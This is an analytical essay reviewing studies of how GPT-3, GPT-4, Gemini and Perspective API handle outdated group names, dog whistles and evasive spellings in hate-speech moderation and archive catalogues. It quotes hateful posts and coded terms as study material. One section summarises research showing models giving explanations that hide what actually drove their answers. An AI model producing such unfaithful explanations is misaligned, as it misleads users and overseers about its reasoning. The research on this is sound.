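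On the day of the 2024 American election, a 4chan user wrote "tank you Abdul. Now get lost", after telling the same person that his "idiotism" had won the election for the writer's side. Mustafa and colleagues, who quote the post, note that a tank is an armoured vehicle, but the misspelling more likely mocks a foreign accent. If so, it is a second clue, along with the undistorted name "Abdul", that the writer is targeting an ethnic or religious group. GPT-4 might detect the rudeness but not the group being targeted. The study doesn't report a score for this post.

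Knowing the setting would help a model judge "Abdul" more than knowing slang would. People on 4chan post anonymously by default, so a writer there can seldom know a stranger's name, and "Abdul" is unlikely to be a real one. On Gab or Telegram, where accounts have names, it might be. GPT-4 received neither the platform's name nor the message the writer was answering, while the annotators at least knew what kind of collection they were labelling.

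### Do the explanations describe what produced the scores?

GPT-4's explanations help explain its scores only if they reflect how it arrived at them. Research on other models gives good reason to doubt that they do. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and they gave plausible arguments for their choice that almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

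Later models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

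*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of group names. The researchers changed one concept in a question at a time, such as a person's gender, and measured how much the answer depended on it. They compared this with how often the model's explanations mentioned the concept. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found cases on a social-bias test where the explanations hid how social bias influenced the answers.

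These experiments used questions with a fixed set of answers, not severity scores, so they don't show how often GPT-4's explanations of its hate scores are misleading. But there is another reason for caution, which is that Mustafa and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a score "along with a brief explanation". If GPT-4 wrote the score first, as that order suggests, the explanation could not have caused the score. It would be GPT-4's account of why such a text might deserve such a score.

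GPT-4's explanation is still good evidence that it knew the religious objection to "Mohammedan", since it could not easily have described the objection without having learned it. The explanation is much weaker evidence of how that knowledge affected the score. GPT-4 wrote that the name might be disrespectful and gave the post 0.1, but the same post with "Muslim" might have scored 0 or 0.1. Only comparing the two scores would show whether the name made a difference. The same caution applies to "wretches", which GPT-4 mentioned, and to "Abdul", which it didn't.

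### Whether 0.1 was a mistake

If 0.1 was too low, GPT-4 may have identified the name as disrespectful but given that too little weight. A clearer prompt might fix this, for example by specifying how much an outdated name should count when the rest of the text is harmless. Or GPT-4 may have mistaken the cheerful sentence for a friendly one by treating "friends" and "boost" as sincere, in which case instructions about names would do little. Scoring the post again with a neutral noun and verb in place of those words would show how much they had lowered the score.

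GPT-4 could mistake a taunt for somebody's name in the "Abdul" posts, but not in the post about a quick boost. The lack of a source or thread is a separate problem that could affect all of the posts. I would hesitate to call that an error by GPT-4, since a person who saw only the twelve words about a quick boost could not tell who was getting it either. The obvious remedy would be to add the preceding messages. If they were about a terrorist attack and GPT-4 still gave the post 0.1, that would be a failure by GPT-4.

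There is also a good case that 0.1 was right. The task was to rate how much hate the text expressed toward Muslims, and the text as written is a statement that some Muslims will help their friends. Its only visible fault is an outdated name that some people use out of habit and a few Muslim institutions still use for themselves, so a score slightly above 0 seems sensible. If GPT-4 gave high scores to every sentence with "Mohammedan", it would no longer distinguish dated words from hateful ones, and it would score football reports and legal textbooks less accurately.

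The main argument against 0.1 is that most of the posts Mustafa and colleagues collected came from 4chan, where somebody who chooses "Mohammedan" over "Muslim" is more likely to be sneering than a retired lawyer in Kolkata would be. But GPT-4 didn't have that information, and 0.1 seems defensible to me for the sentence on its own. Whether it was right for the post in its original thread depends on who "they" were, which the study doesn't include.

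## How people judge outdated group names in old newspapers

We can't call GPT-4's score of 0.1 for a post with "Mohammedan" wrong without knowing how people would judge the same word in the same sentence. Nobody collected such judgements for that post, but a Dutch research group, Brate, Nesterov and colleagues (2021), did for words in old newspapers. *Capturing Contentiousness* reports 21,800 judgements of whether particular words are contentious, meaning inappropriate or otherwise sensitive. The raters often disagreed, and they objected to many words in one article but not in another.

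### The word list and the extracts

The words come from Modest and Lelijveld's *Words Matter* (2018), a guide for museum staff from the Dutch National Museum of World Cultures. For each sensitive term, the guide covers its history, when it is or isn't appropriate, and possible alternatives. Brate and colleagues took 91 single Dutch words from it. The guide treats 76 of them as contentious in at least some contexts, recommends 13 as alternatives, and puts the other two in both groups. The alternatives served as harmless controls, which the test of GPT-4 on distorted names lacked. The list goes beyond outdated group names to include words like "servant" and "dwarf".

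The extracts come from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941, which the National Library of the Netherlands has scanned and converted to text. The researchers searched the articles for the 91 words and drew a sample spread across words, decades and newspapers. They favoured extracts with wording typical of the archive, partly because scanning errors produce strange strings of letters. They called the resulting 2,715 extracts the Contentious Contexts Corpus.

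### What the raters had to decide

Raters saw about five sentences with one word in bold, and chose between "contentious according to current standards", "not contentious", "I don't know" and "illegible". The first option was originally just "contentious". According to Cultural AI's *Dataset Card for Contentious Contexts Corpus*, the group changed it after a pilot to make clear that raters should judge from today's perspective. The group also told raters to choose that option if the word seemed "even slightly contentious".

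That threshold is low, so a unanimous vote means only that everyone saw at least a slight problem, whether the word was dated or vicious. A word can therefore be voted "contentious" and still have a severity score of 0.1.

Humanities scholars judged 150 of the extracts, and 416 paid Dutch speakers then judged 50 each. The researchers collected no demographic information about the scholars and did not analyse the demographic information they had about the paid raters, so we can't compare the views of people the words describe with everyone else's.

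### How much the raters agreed

Brate and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median across batches of 50 extracts was 0.39, excluding the answers "I don't know" and "illegible". The scholars agreed more, with 0.46, 0.50 and 0.65 on their three batches. The people who categorised Islamophobic posts for the GPT-4 study reached 0.8 on a related measure. Although the two tasks were different, old newspapers seem to be much harder to agree about than modern forum posts.

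Removing the 83 raters who agreed least with the others raised the median to 0.50. Brate and colleagues take this as a sign that careful selection can bring paid raters to the level of experts. I'm not convinced, because removing people who disagree will raise agreement whether or not they were careless. A fairer check excluded the 30 paid raters who gave three or more "wrong" answers on five control extracts, on which the scholars had been unanimous. This raised the median only from 0.39 to 0.41. Even the controls were doubtful, since only 40% and 56% of the paid raters agreed with the scholars on two of them.

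The seven scholars disagreed about an extract that mentions creating a special sphere of activity for the "Indo-Europeaan", a colonial-era name for a person of mixed Indonesian and European descent. Two found the name contentious, three did not, and two didn't know. Three of the seven, including one who had accepted the name, used an optional field for other contentious words to point to "race" elsewhere in the extract. A single toxicity score for the whole extract would not show whether a scholar objected to the name or to another word.

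### How often the extract made the difference

Although most of the words came from a list of sensitive terms, a majority of raters objected in only 493 of 2,688 extracts (18%). The majority saw no problem in 2,068, and the remaining 127 had no majority.

A majority of raters found six of the 91 words contentious in every extract where they appeared. One of the six, an old name for the Maroons of Suriname, whose ancestors escaped slavery, appeared in eleven extracts. The majority never found another eleven words contentious. For 52 words, more than half the list, the majority's judgment varied between extracts. For some of the remaining words, raters often answered "I don't know" or failed to reach a majority.

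The figure of 52 probably overstates the influence of context, because some verdicts would vary by chance. Suppose each rater had a 30% chance of objecting to a certain word, whatever the extract. A majority of a seven-person panel would still object about one time in eight, so a word with twenty or so extracts would almost certainly get mixed verdicts. Verdicts may also have varied because different people judged different batches.

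There is better evidence that context matters. At least 220 raters judged the same word contentious in one extract and not contentious in another, so differences between people can't be the whole explanation. Some words also drew unanimous verdicts in both directions, which chance alone would rarely produce. Most raters found "Barbarians" contentious in 7 extracts and acceptable in 15. In one extract they voted seven to none that it was contentious, and in another eight to none that it wasn't.

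Brate and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a given rater would usually object to a word, based on the words that appeared near it in the newspapers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on contentious and non-contentious words, was about 0.77, against 0.55 for a baseline that used only how often each rater objected. The classifier did not use the extract, so it would have given the same answer for every use of "barbarians".

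### What the writer meant and how it reads now

An outdated name can be judged by what it meant to its writer or by how it reads today. These standards can give different answers, as they do for the extract in which all seven raters objected to "barbarians". It concerns a rich Chinese man whom "fate" has brought among "the barbarians (non-Chinese)" and who wants a wife of his own tribe. (The English version in the paper has him bringing fate to the barbarians, and calls him a "Chinaman", but the Dutch uses the ordinary word for a Chinese person. A model that read only the translation would be judging a more offensive text than the raters did.)

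The bracket suggests that the writer was borrowing a Chinese point of view, from which the barbarians included the newspaper's own Dutch readers. The sentence may well be a joke at the Chinese man's expense, but it hardly expresses contempt for the people it calls barbarians. The word was probably harmless by the writer's standard, but every rater found it contentious by today's. Brate and colleagues' explanation is that it describes people as uncivilised.

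In the extract that all eight raters accepted, by contrast, a socialist writer promises revenge without "the barbarians' weapons", using the "spiritual sword" of propaganda instead. The writer clearly meant "barbarians" as an insult, but aimed it at political enemies rather than an ethnic group.

The corpus contains only present-day judgments. If a model called "barbarians" harmless in the article about the Chinese man, it would disagree with all seven raters, but it might be right about what the writer meant. A fair test has to specify whether the model should judge a term by present-day standards or by what the writer meant.

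People can disagree even about today's standard. Harvard's Peabody Museum had to decide what to do about "Bushman" in a family's photograph catalogues from southwest Africa. The museum's *The Marshall IMLS Grant and Resources for Reparative Description* notes that some Indigenous people still use the name while others find it offensive. An alternative in the same catalogues, "!Kung", is also thought outdated and more accurately refers to a group of languages.

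A group's current members may also object to names that its past members used for themselves. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) describes archivists and other heritage professionals discussing a request that the University of Edinburgh's archive replace a name in a catalogue with the currently accepted "Gypsy Roma Traveler". One participant asked whether the decision belonged to today's community or to "the person whose own voice it is". Another said that trans people in the past described themselves in terms that are now offensive, and thought catalogues should keep those terms as part of trans history.

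The historical standard may be harder for language models. Franzese and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that models tend to treat words that are offensive now as if they had always been so. To find words that had changed, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash a list of 522 candidates and asked each model to pick out the hateful ones, once as a linguist of the early twentieth century and once as a modern linguist. They counted a word as changed if it was picked in only one of the two roles.

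Repeated runs of the same model produced lists of changed words that overlapped by only about 20% on average, and single runs of the two models overlapped by about 5%. The lists varied partly because of the method, in which a mistake in either role adds or removes a word. The researchers got a usable list by pooling ten runs per model and keeping the 23 words that both models had found. They then checked those words by hand and rejected four. The models saw the words without sentences, so they might do better if given a newspaper article. Still, I wouldn't trust a single answer from a model about whether a name was offensive in 1910.

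### The DE-BIAS tool

The largest published test of language models on outdated terms in heritage records comes from DE-BIAS, an EU-funded project. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's software, which searches catalogue descriptions for 687 contentious terms in English, German, Dutch, French and Italian. When it finds one, it leaves the word in place and shows the reader an explanation. The project applies today's standard to records of any age, partly because the date is often unknown.

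The software first reduces each word to its dictionary form and compares it with the list. It discards matches inside proper names, such as the Italian surname Sordo, which also means "deaf". About a quarter of the terms also have innocent uses, and a language model decides those cases. "Caucasian", for example, is an old racial category but also an ordinary word for somebody from the Caucasus. The prompt contains the project's explanation of why the term can be contentious, the text, and a yes-or-no question. The test therefore measures whether a model can apply an explanation, and it doesn't show whether the model could have supplied the term's history itself.

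To check the results, 145 people, including heritage professionals and members of affected communities, voted on whether more than 3,000 of the software's flags were correct. Without a language model, 71% of the flags were correct, compared with 87% with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Adding the model slowed the software from about 15,000 characters per second to about 800. At those speeds, the 690 million characters of catalogue text that the researchers used to time it would take about half a day without the model and ten days with it.

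They compared seven small open models, and the results varied far more by language than the overall figure suggests.

| Language | Lowest precision among the seven models | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| English | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| German | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Italian | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues attribute the high French and Italian scores to the small share of ambiguous terms in those lists. Dutch has many ambiguous terms, and the models were probably trained on less Dutch. Larger models did not always score higher. In Dutch, the largest dense model, with 24 billion parameters, scored 0.66, while one with 8 billion scored 0.76.

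These figures cover only precision. The researchers chose their test texts by searching for listed terms, so they could not estimate how many contentious uses the software misses. A language model that answered "no" too readily could improve precision while missing offensive uses.

Most known errors are false alarms on words that also have an innocent sense, and catalogue entries are often too short to show which sense is meant. The English edition of the DE-BIAS (2024) vocabulary marks some terms that the software ignores, because they needed context that was often missing and caused frequent false positives. Software that checks for listed words also can't detect what a description leaves out, such as a same-sex relationship. Community members told the project that such omissions were a persistent problem.

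Europeana, a website that brings together records from more than 3,200 European institutions, has run the software on 7.9 million records. This produced about 77,000 flags, roughly one per hundred records. If 13% of those flags were wrong, readers would see about 10,000 mistaken warnings. The real number could be quite different, because the test set deliberately overrepresented rare terms.

### Chat models and photograph records

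Chat models can also look for outdated names without a list. *'Appears to be about'* (Wise, Fenlon and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such studies, one with Anthropic's Claude and one with three other models. Both found that the models could identify harmful language in existing archive records, but the summary gives no error rates. Roke, who manages archival technology at Emory University's libraries and ran the Claude study, warns that models can overinterpret, so people need to oversee them. In an archive, that could mean a model reads contempt into a plain description.

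*Initial Assessment*, a page of prompts for testing models on Emory's African American photograph collection, shows how hard it is to ask a model for a score. The model has to find terms that are both outdated and potentially harmful, then rate the record from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means "severely harmful", while 2, 3 and 4 mean frequent, moderate and minimal "instances", so a record with one vicious word fits both 1 and 4. The prompt also includes a warning that the collection may contain harmful language, which could encourage the model to find some.

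Nobody seems to have given the Dutch newspaper extracts to a recent chat model and published a comparison with the human verdicts. The experiment would be easy to run, but accuracy alone would be a poor measure, since 81% of the extracts with a clear majority verdict were judged not contentious.

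## What language models know about dog whistles, and when they spot one

The DE-BIAS software gave its language models an explanation of each contentious term. In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3 without such explanations, and it seldom gave the hidden meaning of a dog whistle until the prompt hinted that there was one. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), Kruk, Marchini and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models whole sentences and found that a model could correctly report that a sentence contained a dog whistle without being able to identify the words. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the scores show only how models performed in 2023 and 2024.

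### The glossary

Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and wikis. Each entry has an explanation and at least one real example. They classify 193 of the terms, such as "family values", as formal, meaning they began offline or would suit a mainstream politician's speech. The other 147 began online. Antisemitic, racist and transphobic terms have more than 70 entries each, and Islamophobic terms have 16.

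Someone had already exposed nearly all of these terms, which is how the researchers found them. The models' training text may well include the articles and wiki pages that explain them. The glossary therefore tests fairly well-known dog whistles, and a model that does well on it could still miss one that nobody has written about. The researchers say they are outsiders to almost all the groups that use these terms, and that insiders have little reason to help.

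Finding dog whistles that aren't already listed is a separate and difficult task. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave existing methods a few known dog whistles and a large collection of posts, and most of the words the methods returned were wrong.

### Asking GPT-3 for the hidden meaning

Each prompt in the GPT-3 test began a sentence about what a term means, and GPT-3 completed it. The researchers used twelve versions of the prompt. Six included the word "secretly", as in "'cosmopolitan' secretly means", and ten of the twelve began with one of five definitions of "dog whistle". The researchers tested 480 forms of the terms, counting variants such as emojis and their descriptions, and Mendelsohn checked all 5,760 answers by hand.

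| Share of answers with the hidden meaning | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of "dog whistle" | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 was more than six times as likely to give a dog whistle's hidden meaning when the prompt included both hints as when it included neither. For 80.3% of the dog whistles, at least one answer contained the hidden meaning. GPT-3 evidently could explain many dog whistles that it didn't explain when the prompt simply asked what a word meant.

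The 8.5% isn't really a failure, though, because "worldly" is a good definition of "cosmopolitan" and the one most people who ask want. The hints changed what GPT-3 was being asked as much as they helped it answer.

The prompts also made guessing easier. If a prompt describes coded political language and says that "international banker" has a secret meaning, a model could infer the antisemitic meaning from general knowledge of conspiracy theories. The researchers asked only about terms in their glossary, not ordinary words such as "librarian", so we can't tell how often GPT-3 would have invented secret meanings for ordinary words.

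In another test, they asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles and checked the terms it suggested most often. On average, 66.8% were correct, ranging from 50% for transphobic terms to 91.3% when the prompt named no particular group. The marking was strict, because a real dog whistle missing from the glossary could count as an error. But some suggestions were clearly wrong, such as conspiracy theories stated openly rather than in code.

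GPT-3 may also have contained more knowledge than even the best prompt brought out. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the factual knowledge in three language models' outputs with the knowledge detectable from their internal workings. The internal measure found more knowledge in every case, by 40% on average. The study covered ordinary facts, so it gives no estimate for slang.

A moderation system has a harder job than GPT-3 had here, because it isn't given the word that might be a dog whistle. Adding a definition of "dog whistle" to a moderation prompt is easy, and these results suggest it would help the model use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't. It might also lead the model to flag innocent posts, which this experiment couldn't measure.

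### Which terms GPT-3 knew

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of answers about formal terms and 29.4% about online ones. Adding "secretly" helped substantially with formal terms but hardly at all with online ones, probably because GPT-3 had less knowledge of them. The listing test results fit this explanation, since GPT-3 produced 69.4% of the glossary's formal terms without being shown them but only 12.9% of the online ones.

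GPT-3's results also varied widely by target group. It gave the hidden meaning in 65.4% of answers for Islamophobic terms, 46.2% for antisemitic ones and 22.9% for transphobic ones. The Islamophobic figure is less impressive than it looks, because one of the terms GPT-3 readily identified, "radical Islam", names the religion. A model needs little inside knowledge to work out whom that phrase is about, so identifying it is almost no evidence that the model can interpret codes like "Abdul".

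GPT-3's performance also depended on how a term refers to its target. It did well with names of people who stand for a whole group, such as George Soros for Jews (61.8%). It did much worse with labels arbitrarily connected to their target (26.1%), such as "Skype" and "Yahoo", which white supremacists on 4chan adopted in place of slurs. Unlike distorted names, these labels have spellings that give no clue to their target.

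GPT-3 also tended to miss common phrases with a rare second meaning, such as "poisoning the well", which usually refers to a debating trick but can also evoke a medieval accusation against Jews. Nearly all uses of such a phrase in the training text have the innocent meaning.

Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have learned the terms either from extremist posts that use them or from articles that expose them. They propose testing this by training models with and without the articles. A model that learns from use could pick up a new code as soon as it spreads, while one that depends on articles couldn't do so until a journalist or researcher had written about it. The better results for formal terms fit learning from articles, since the press writes far more about politicians' phrases than about forum slang. But politicians also use those phrases more often in public, so GPT-3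 could have learned them from use instead.

### GPT-4 and "Did you see Kyle?"

Mendelsohn and colleagues also gave GPT-4 five real messages. The prompt defined "dog whistle" and told GPT-4 to identify the one in each message, so GPT-4 never had to decide whether a message contained one. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and leave a proper test to later work. *IYKYK* (2025) has since examined extremist slang in more depth.

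GPT-4 identified both the coded words and their meaning in two politicians' remarks, one about "the cosmopolitan elite" and the other about men in "inner cities" who don't work. It did less well with two messages about transgender people. In one, it recognised the hostility but did not identify the hashtag the researchers had in mind. In the other, it identified a row of coloured hearts and correctly connected them with women's suffrage, but missed that opponents of transgender rights had adopted them.

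The fifth message was "Did you see Kyle? He's about this tall". The joke is that "see Kyle" sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil", and the second sentence presumably goes with a raised arm. GPT-4 answered that the message could refer to a white supremacist "K" hand sign, in which the fingers form the letters "W" and "P". It added that the name Kyle is "sometimes associated with white supremacist groups". GPT-4 identified the right ideology, but its explanation was false and doesn't make sense, since a sign that spells "WP" isn't a "K".

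GPT-4 may have reached the right answer by elimination. The prompt guaranteed a hidden political message, the sentence offered almost no clues, and white supremacy is a likely guess for any American dog whistle. If so, GPT-4 might have given the same answer for a harmless message about a teacher looking for a lost boy called Kyle. The trial included no harmless messages, so we don't know whether it would have.

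The false explanation could also do harm. A moderator who trusted it might start watching for people called Kyle, and would still miss the same pun with another name. Five messages are far too few to show how often this happens, but the case shows that a model can give a correct verdict and a confident explanation without understanding the message.

### Presence, words and meaning

Kruk and colleagues tested four models on the same problem at a larger scale, using 100 sentences. Fifty used a one-word dog whistle from the glossary in its coded sense, 25 used such a word innocently, and 25 contained no such word. Two of the researchers labelled the sentences separately and kept only those they agreed on.

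The models had to judge whether each sentence contained a dog whistle and, if so, identify the words and explain what they meant. They did this first without worked examples (zero-shot) and then with a few (few-shot). For comparison, 62 crowdworkers gave 720 answers. Their task was easier in one respect, because they chose the words and meanings from lists of seven options, including "not sure".

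The percentages in the table are the published accuracies. The numbers in brackets, which are not in the paper, estimate how many of the roughly 50 coded sentences were answered correctly or, for the crowdworkers, how many of every 100 answers were correct.

| | Is there a dog whistle? | Which words? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66.8% (31) | 49.0% (13) | 47.3% (11) |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 85.0% (45) | 59.8% (18) | 54.6% (13) |
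| GPT-4, few-shot | 86.6% (45) | 71.1% (30) | 67.0% (26) |
| Gemini, few-shot | 86.7% (49) | 75.5% (38) | 73.5% (36) |

The accuracies include the harmless sentences, so a system that never flagged anything would score 50% on every question. Zero-shot GPT-4's 54.6% for meaning is only slightly above that baseline, and the crowdworkers' 47.3% is below it.

The bracketed numbers come from combining accuracy with F1. If c is the number of coded sentences answered correctly, then

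F1 = 2c ÷ (2c + number of errors)

On the first question, zero-shot GPT-4 made 15 errors in 100 sentences and had an F1 of 0.857, which gives c = 45. It therefore missed 5 coded sentences and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones. The same calculation gives about 18 for the words and 13 for the meaning. (Those two percentages fit 97 sentences better than 100, so a few may have dropped out, which would change the counts only slightly.)

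When zero-shot GPT-4 correctly flagged a coded sentence, it got the dog whistle's meaning right less than a third of the time. Kruk and colleagues report that models often picked out other language in the sentence that was provocative but not coded. Such a flag is right only by luck, and the model would probably have missed the same dog whistle in a politer sentence.

Worked examples did not change the number of coded sentences that GPT-4 flagged, but they doubled the number it could explain, from about 13 to about 26. Some of that improvement may have come from the examples showing GPT-4 how much of a sentence to quote, since an answer that quotes too much can count as wrong. In the "Kyle" trial, GPT-4 quoted the entire message, including the dog whistle, and the researchers still marked it as missed.

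The crowdworkers' results show that people also flag things for the wrong reasons. They gave the right meaning for only about 11 of their 31 correct flags, a slightly higher share than zero-shot GPT-4's. The crowdworkers were members of the public rather than experts on extremism, and Kruk and colleagues leave a comparison with experts to future work.

### How far to trust a correct flag

A flag with a missing or wrong explanation is still useful if a person reads every flagged post, because it brings the post to their attention. It is much less useful if the platform has to tell the writer which rule the post broke, or if a researcher wants to count antisemitic and Islamophobic posts separately. For those purposes, zero-shot GPT-4 was right about 13 times in 50.

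Outside a test, many of GPT-4's flags would be wrong. In the test, where half the sentences were coded, zero-shot GPT-4 flagged 90% of the coded sentences and 20% of the harmless ones, so 45 of its 55 flags were right. If only one post in a hundred contained a dog whistle, then out of 10,000 posts, GPT-4 would flag 90 of the 100 coded ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless ones at the same rates, and only about 4% of its flags would be right.

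GPT-4's false-alarm rate on real posts could be lower than 20%, since most posts contain no suspicious word, but it could be far higher on posts that do. The paper doesn't break down the ten false alarms. If all of them came from the 25 sentences that used a dog whistle word innocently, as in a hotel's "globalist" members, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 40% of those sentences.

### Sorting sentences with the meaning supplied

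Since the models were unreliable at finding and explaining dog whistles, Kruk and colleagues set a second task in which the prompt explained a term's hidden meaning. The prompt also contained about ten sentences that used the term. The model had to pick out those that used it in the coded sense and give a reason for each verdict. The test set had 124 sentences covering 13 terms.

The researchers ran the same prompt up to five times and kept only the verdicts that never changed. This can remove many of a model's mistakes if they vary from run to run, but it also discards some correct verdicts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model wrongly calls one sentence coded in 30% of runs and correctly recognises another as coded in 80%. If the runs are independent, the mistake will appear in all of three runs only 2.7% of the time, and the correct verdict 51% of the time. Repeating the prompt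 doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

With this method, GPT-4's precision on coded sentences reached 96.2%, but its recall fell. The precision figure is less reliable than it looks because, in a set of 124 sentences, it can reflect at most four false positives. Simply reducing the randomness of the model's output worked less well and lowered precision by up to ten points.

Gemini had done best at the first task, but it got much worse at the second as the number of runs increased. Blocked or refused answers also limit a model's usefulness for finding hateful text. Google's software blocked some of Gemini's answers, often when a sentence contained a word like "terrorists" or "groomers", even after the researchers had turned off the adjustable safety filters. Mixtral answered only when the prompt described the task as content moderation.

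Kruk and colleagues then used GPT-4, with three runs per verdict, to sort 100,000 texts from Reddit and the Congressional Record that contained a term from the glossary. This produced the Silent Signals dataset of 16,550 examples. When they checked 400 of these by hand, precision was 85.3%, well below the figure from the small test. At that rate, about 2,400 of the examples are wrong. Precision would probably have been even lower if they hadn't excluded or cut back a few terms that are nearly always innocent, such as "single" and "federal reserve".

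Some of the errors arguably came from the glossary. For example, it lists "terrorist" as a dog whistle against Muslims, but some Reddit users apply the term to liberals. If such cases count as correct, precision rises to 89.4%.

Most of the remaining errors involved speakers who discussed a hidden meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, for example, the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned of fears in the Muslim world that the United States would turn its campaign against terrorism "into a war against Islam". GPT-4 was right that her use of "terrorist" touched on the supposed link between Muslims and terrorism, but she was objecting to that link. A moderation system with this weakness would penalise people for criticising prejudice.

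This method suits a researcher who wants a large collection of examples and can discard many of them. It suits moderation less well, because a platform still has to decide what to do with the posts whose verdicts changed. It also works only for terms that somebody has already found and explained.

### When an example sentence helps

Both studies leave open whether seeing a term in use helps a model work out its meaning. Kruk and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 to define dog whistles, first without context and then with three to seven sentences that used them in the coded sense. It gave fully correct definitions for 69.2% of the terms in both conditions. Including partly correct definitions, the figure was 84.6% without the sentences and 92.3% with them. These percentages would fit a test of 13 terms, which would mean the sentences raised the number of at least partly correct definitions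 by one.

Context made much more difference with evasive spellings, such as "coc@!ne" for "cocaine", which people use to get forbidden words past moderation software. In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, a 2024 workshop paper, Fillies and Paschke asked GPT-4 to identify the intended word or idea behind each term in a list. It identified 79.4% of them from the term alone and 98.5% when they also gave it an example sentence.

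The two kinds of term probably differ because an evasive spelling often makes no sense if read literally, so the reader has to look for another word, and the rest of the sentence narrows the choice. A good dog whistle makes sense with its innocent meaning. "We need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" can be read as a statement about worldliness, so the reader has no need to look for another meaning. Fillies and Paschke also took their terms from published research, so GPT-4 may have known many of them already. In addition, most evasive spellings have nothing to do with hatred of a group.

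More recent models are still better at judging a post than at locating the code in it. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained a disguised expression. All the prompts included four worked examples. GPT-5.4 judged 78.5% of the posts correctly but found only 48.3% of the disguised expressions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 82.2% correctly and found 61.8%. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because a post could contain several expressions and the posts covered topics such as sex and drugs as well as abuse.

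Adding a description of eleven ways to disguise a meaning raised the share of expressions GPT-5.4 found to 62.3%. Like the definitions of "dog whistle" in the GPT-3 prompts, the description named no particular term. GPT-5.4's precision fell from 0.79 to 0.71, so a larger share of the expressions it reported were wrong. But with two older, narrower lists of disguises in the prompt, all three models judged fewer posts correctly than with no list.

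## Replacing the group name in an otherwise unchanged hateful text

In the dog whistle tests, a chat model could judge a sentence correctly from the surrounding words without recognising the code. Two research groups isolated the effect of the name by changing only what a hateful text called its target. Both tested Perspective API, a classifier rather than a chat model, so their results don't apply directly to GPT-4. But they measured how much the name alone can change a score, which Mustafa and colleagues did not do for "Mohammedan".

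### How Perspective API produces a score

To train Perspective, Jigsaw has several non-experts label each comment using a simple definition of toxicity, then combines their answers (Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević, 2024, *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?*). It then trains a neural network to predict the combined answer from the text. The training set for its newest model had 38 million records (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022, *A New Generation of Perspective API*).

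Jigsaw launched that model in December 2021 for ten additional languages. English and German, the languages of the two replacement experiments, stayed on older models at the time. According to Mendelsohn and colleagues, Jigsaw built the older models by training large multilingual models based on BERT, then using them to train a smaller, faster network for each language. These networks are convolutional, so they look for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words.

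A network trained on ordinary readers' labels can learn to miss the same hate those readers miss. In *How toxic is antisemitism?*, Mihaljević and Steffen (2023) describe a comment from Jigsaw's published training data that calls its targets "occultist blood suckers" and claims that "the zionists" wanted Hillary Clinton elected so that she would start a third world war. Fifty-four people rated the comment, and its average toxicity was 0.33. A network that reproduced their judgement perfectly would score it well below the usual cut-offs.

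Lees and colleagues' own tests show a similar weakness. They measured how often a model scores a toxic text above a harmless one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. The larger version of their new model reached 0.977 on English comments that clients had sent to Perspective, but only 0.607 on covert toxicity, such as microaggressions, even after extra training for that task.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will shut down at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It gives lower demand for a standalone service as one reason. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used Perspective since 2017, almost two billion times a day.

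Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still study them after the shutdown. But researchers can't use the archive to find out what score a text would have received with a different group name in it. Unless Jigsaw releases the models, nobody outside Google will be able to repeat or extend the replacement experiments after December.

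### Standard names, slurs and dog whistles in 237 templates

Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, such as "Never trust a single word said by a ___". They filled the blanks with standard names for Black, Jewish or transgender people, with slurs, or with dog whistles from their glossary. This produced 7,665 sentences.

On average, Perspective gave the sentences with dog whistles the lowest scores. This was true for all three target groups and for all three attributes that the researchers checked, which were toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack. (Perspective defines an identity attack as a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity.)

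Some of that drop may be correct, since Perspective predicts readers' reactions and most readers would take "Hollywood elites are disgusting" as a complaint about rich people in the film industry. The templates are also cruder than most speech that contains dog whistles. For example, no politician would use "cosmopolitan" to fill the blank in "I will cut their ___ throats".

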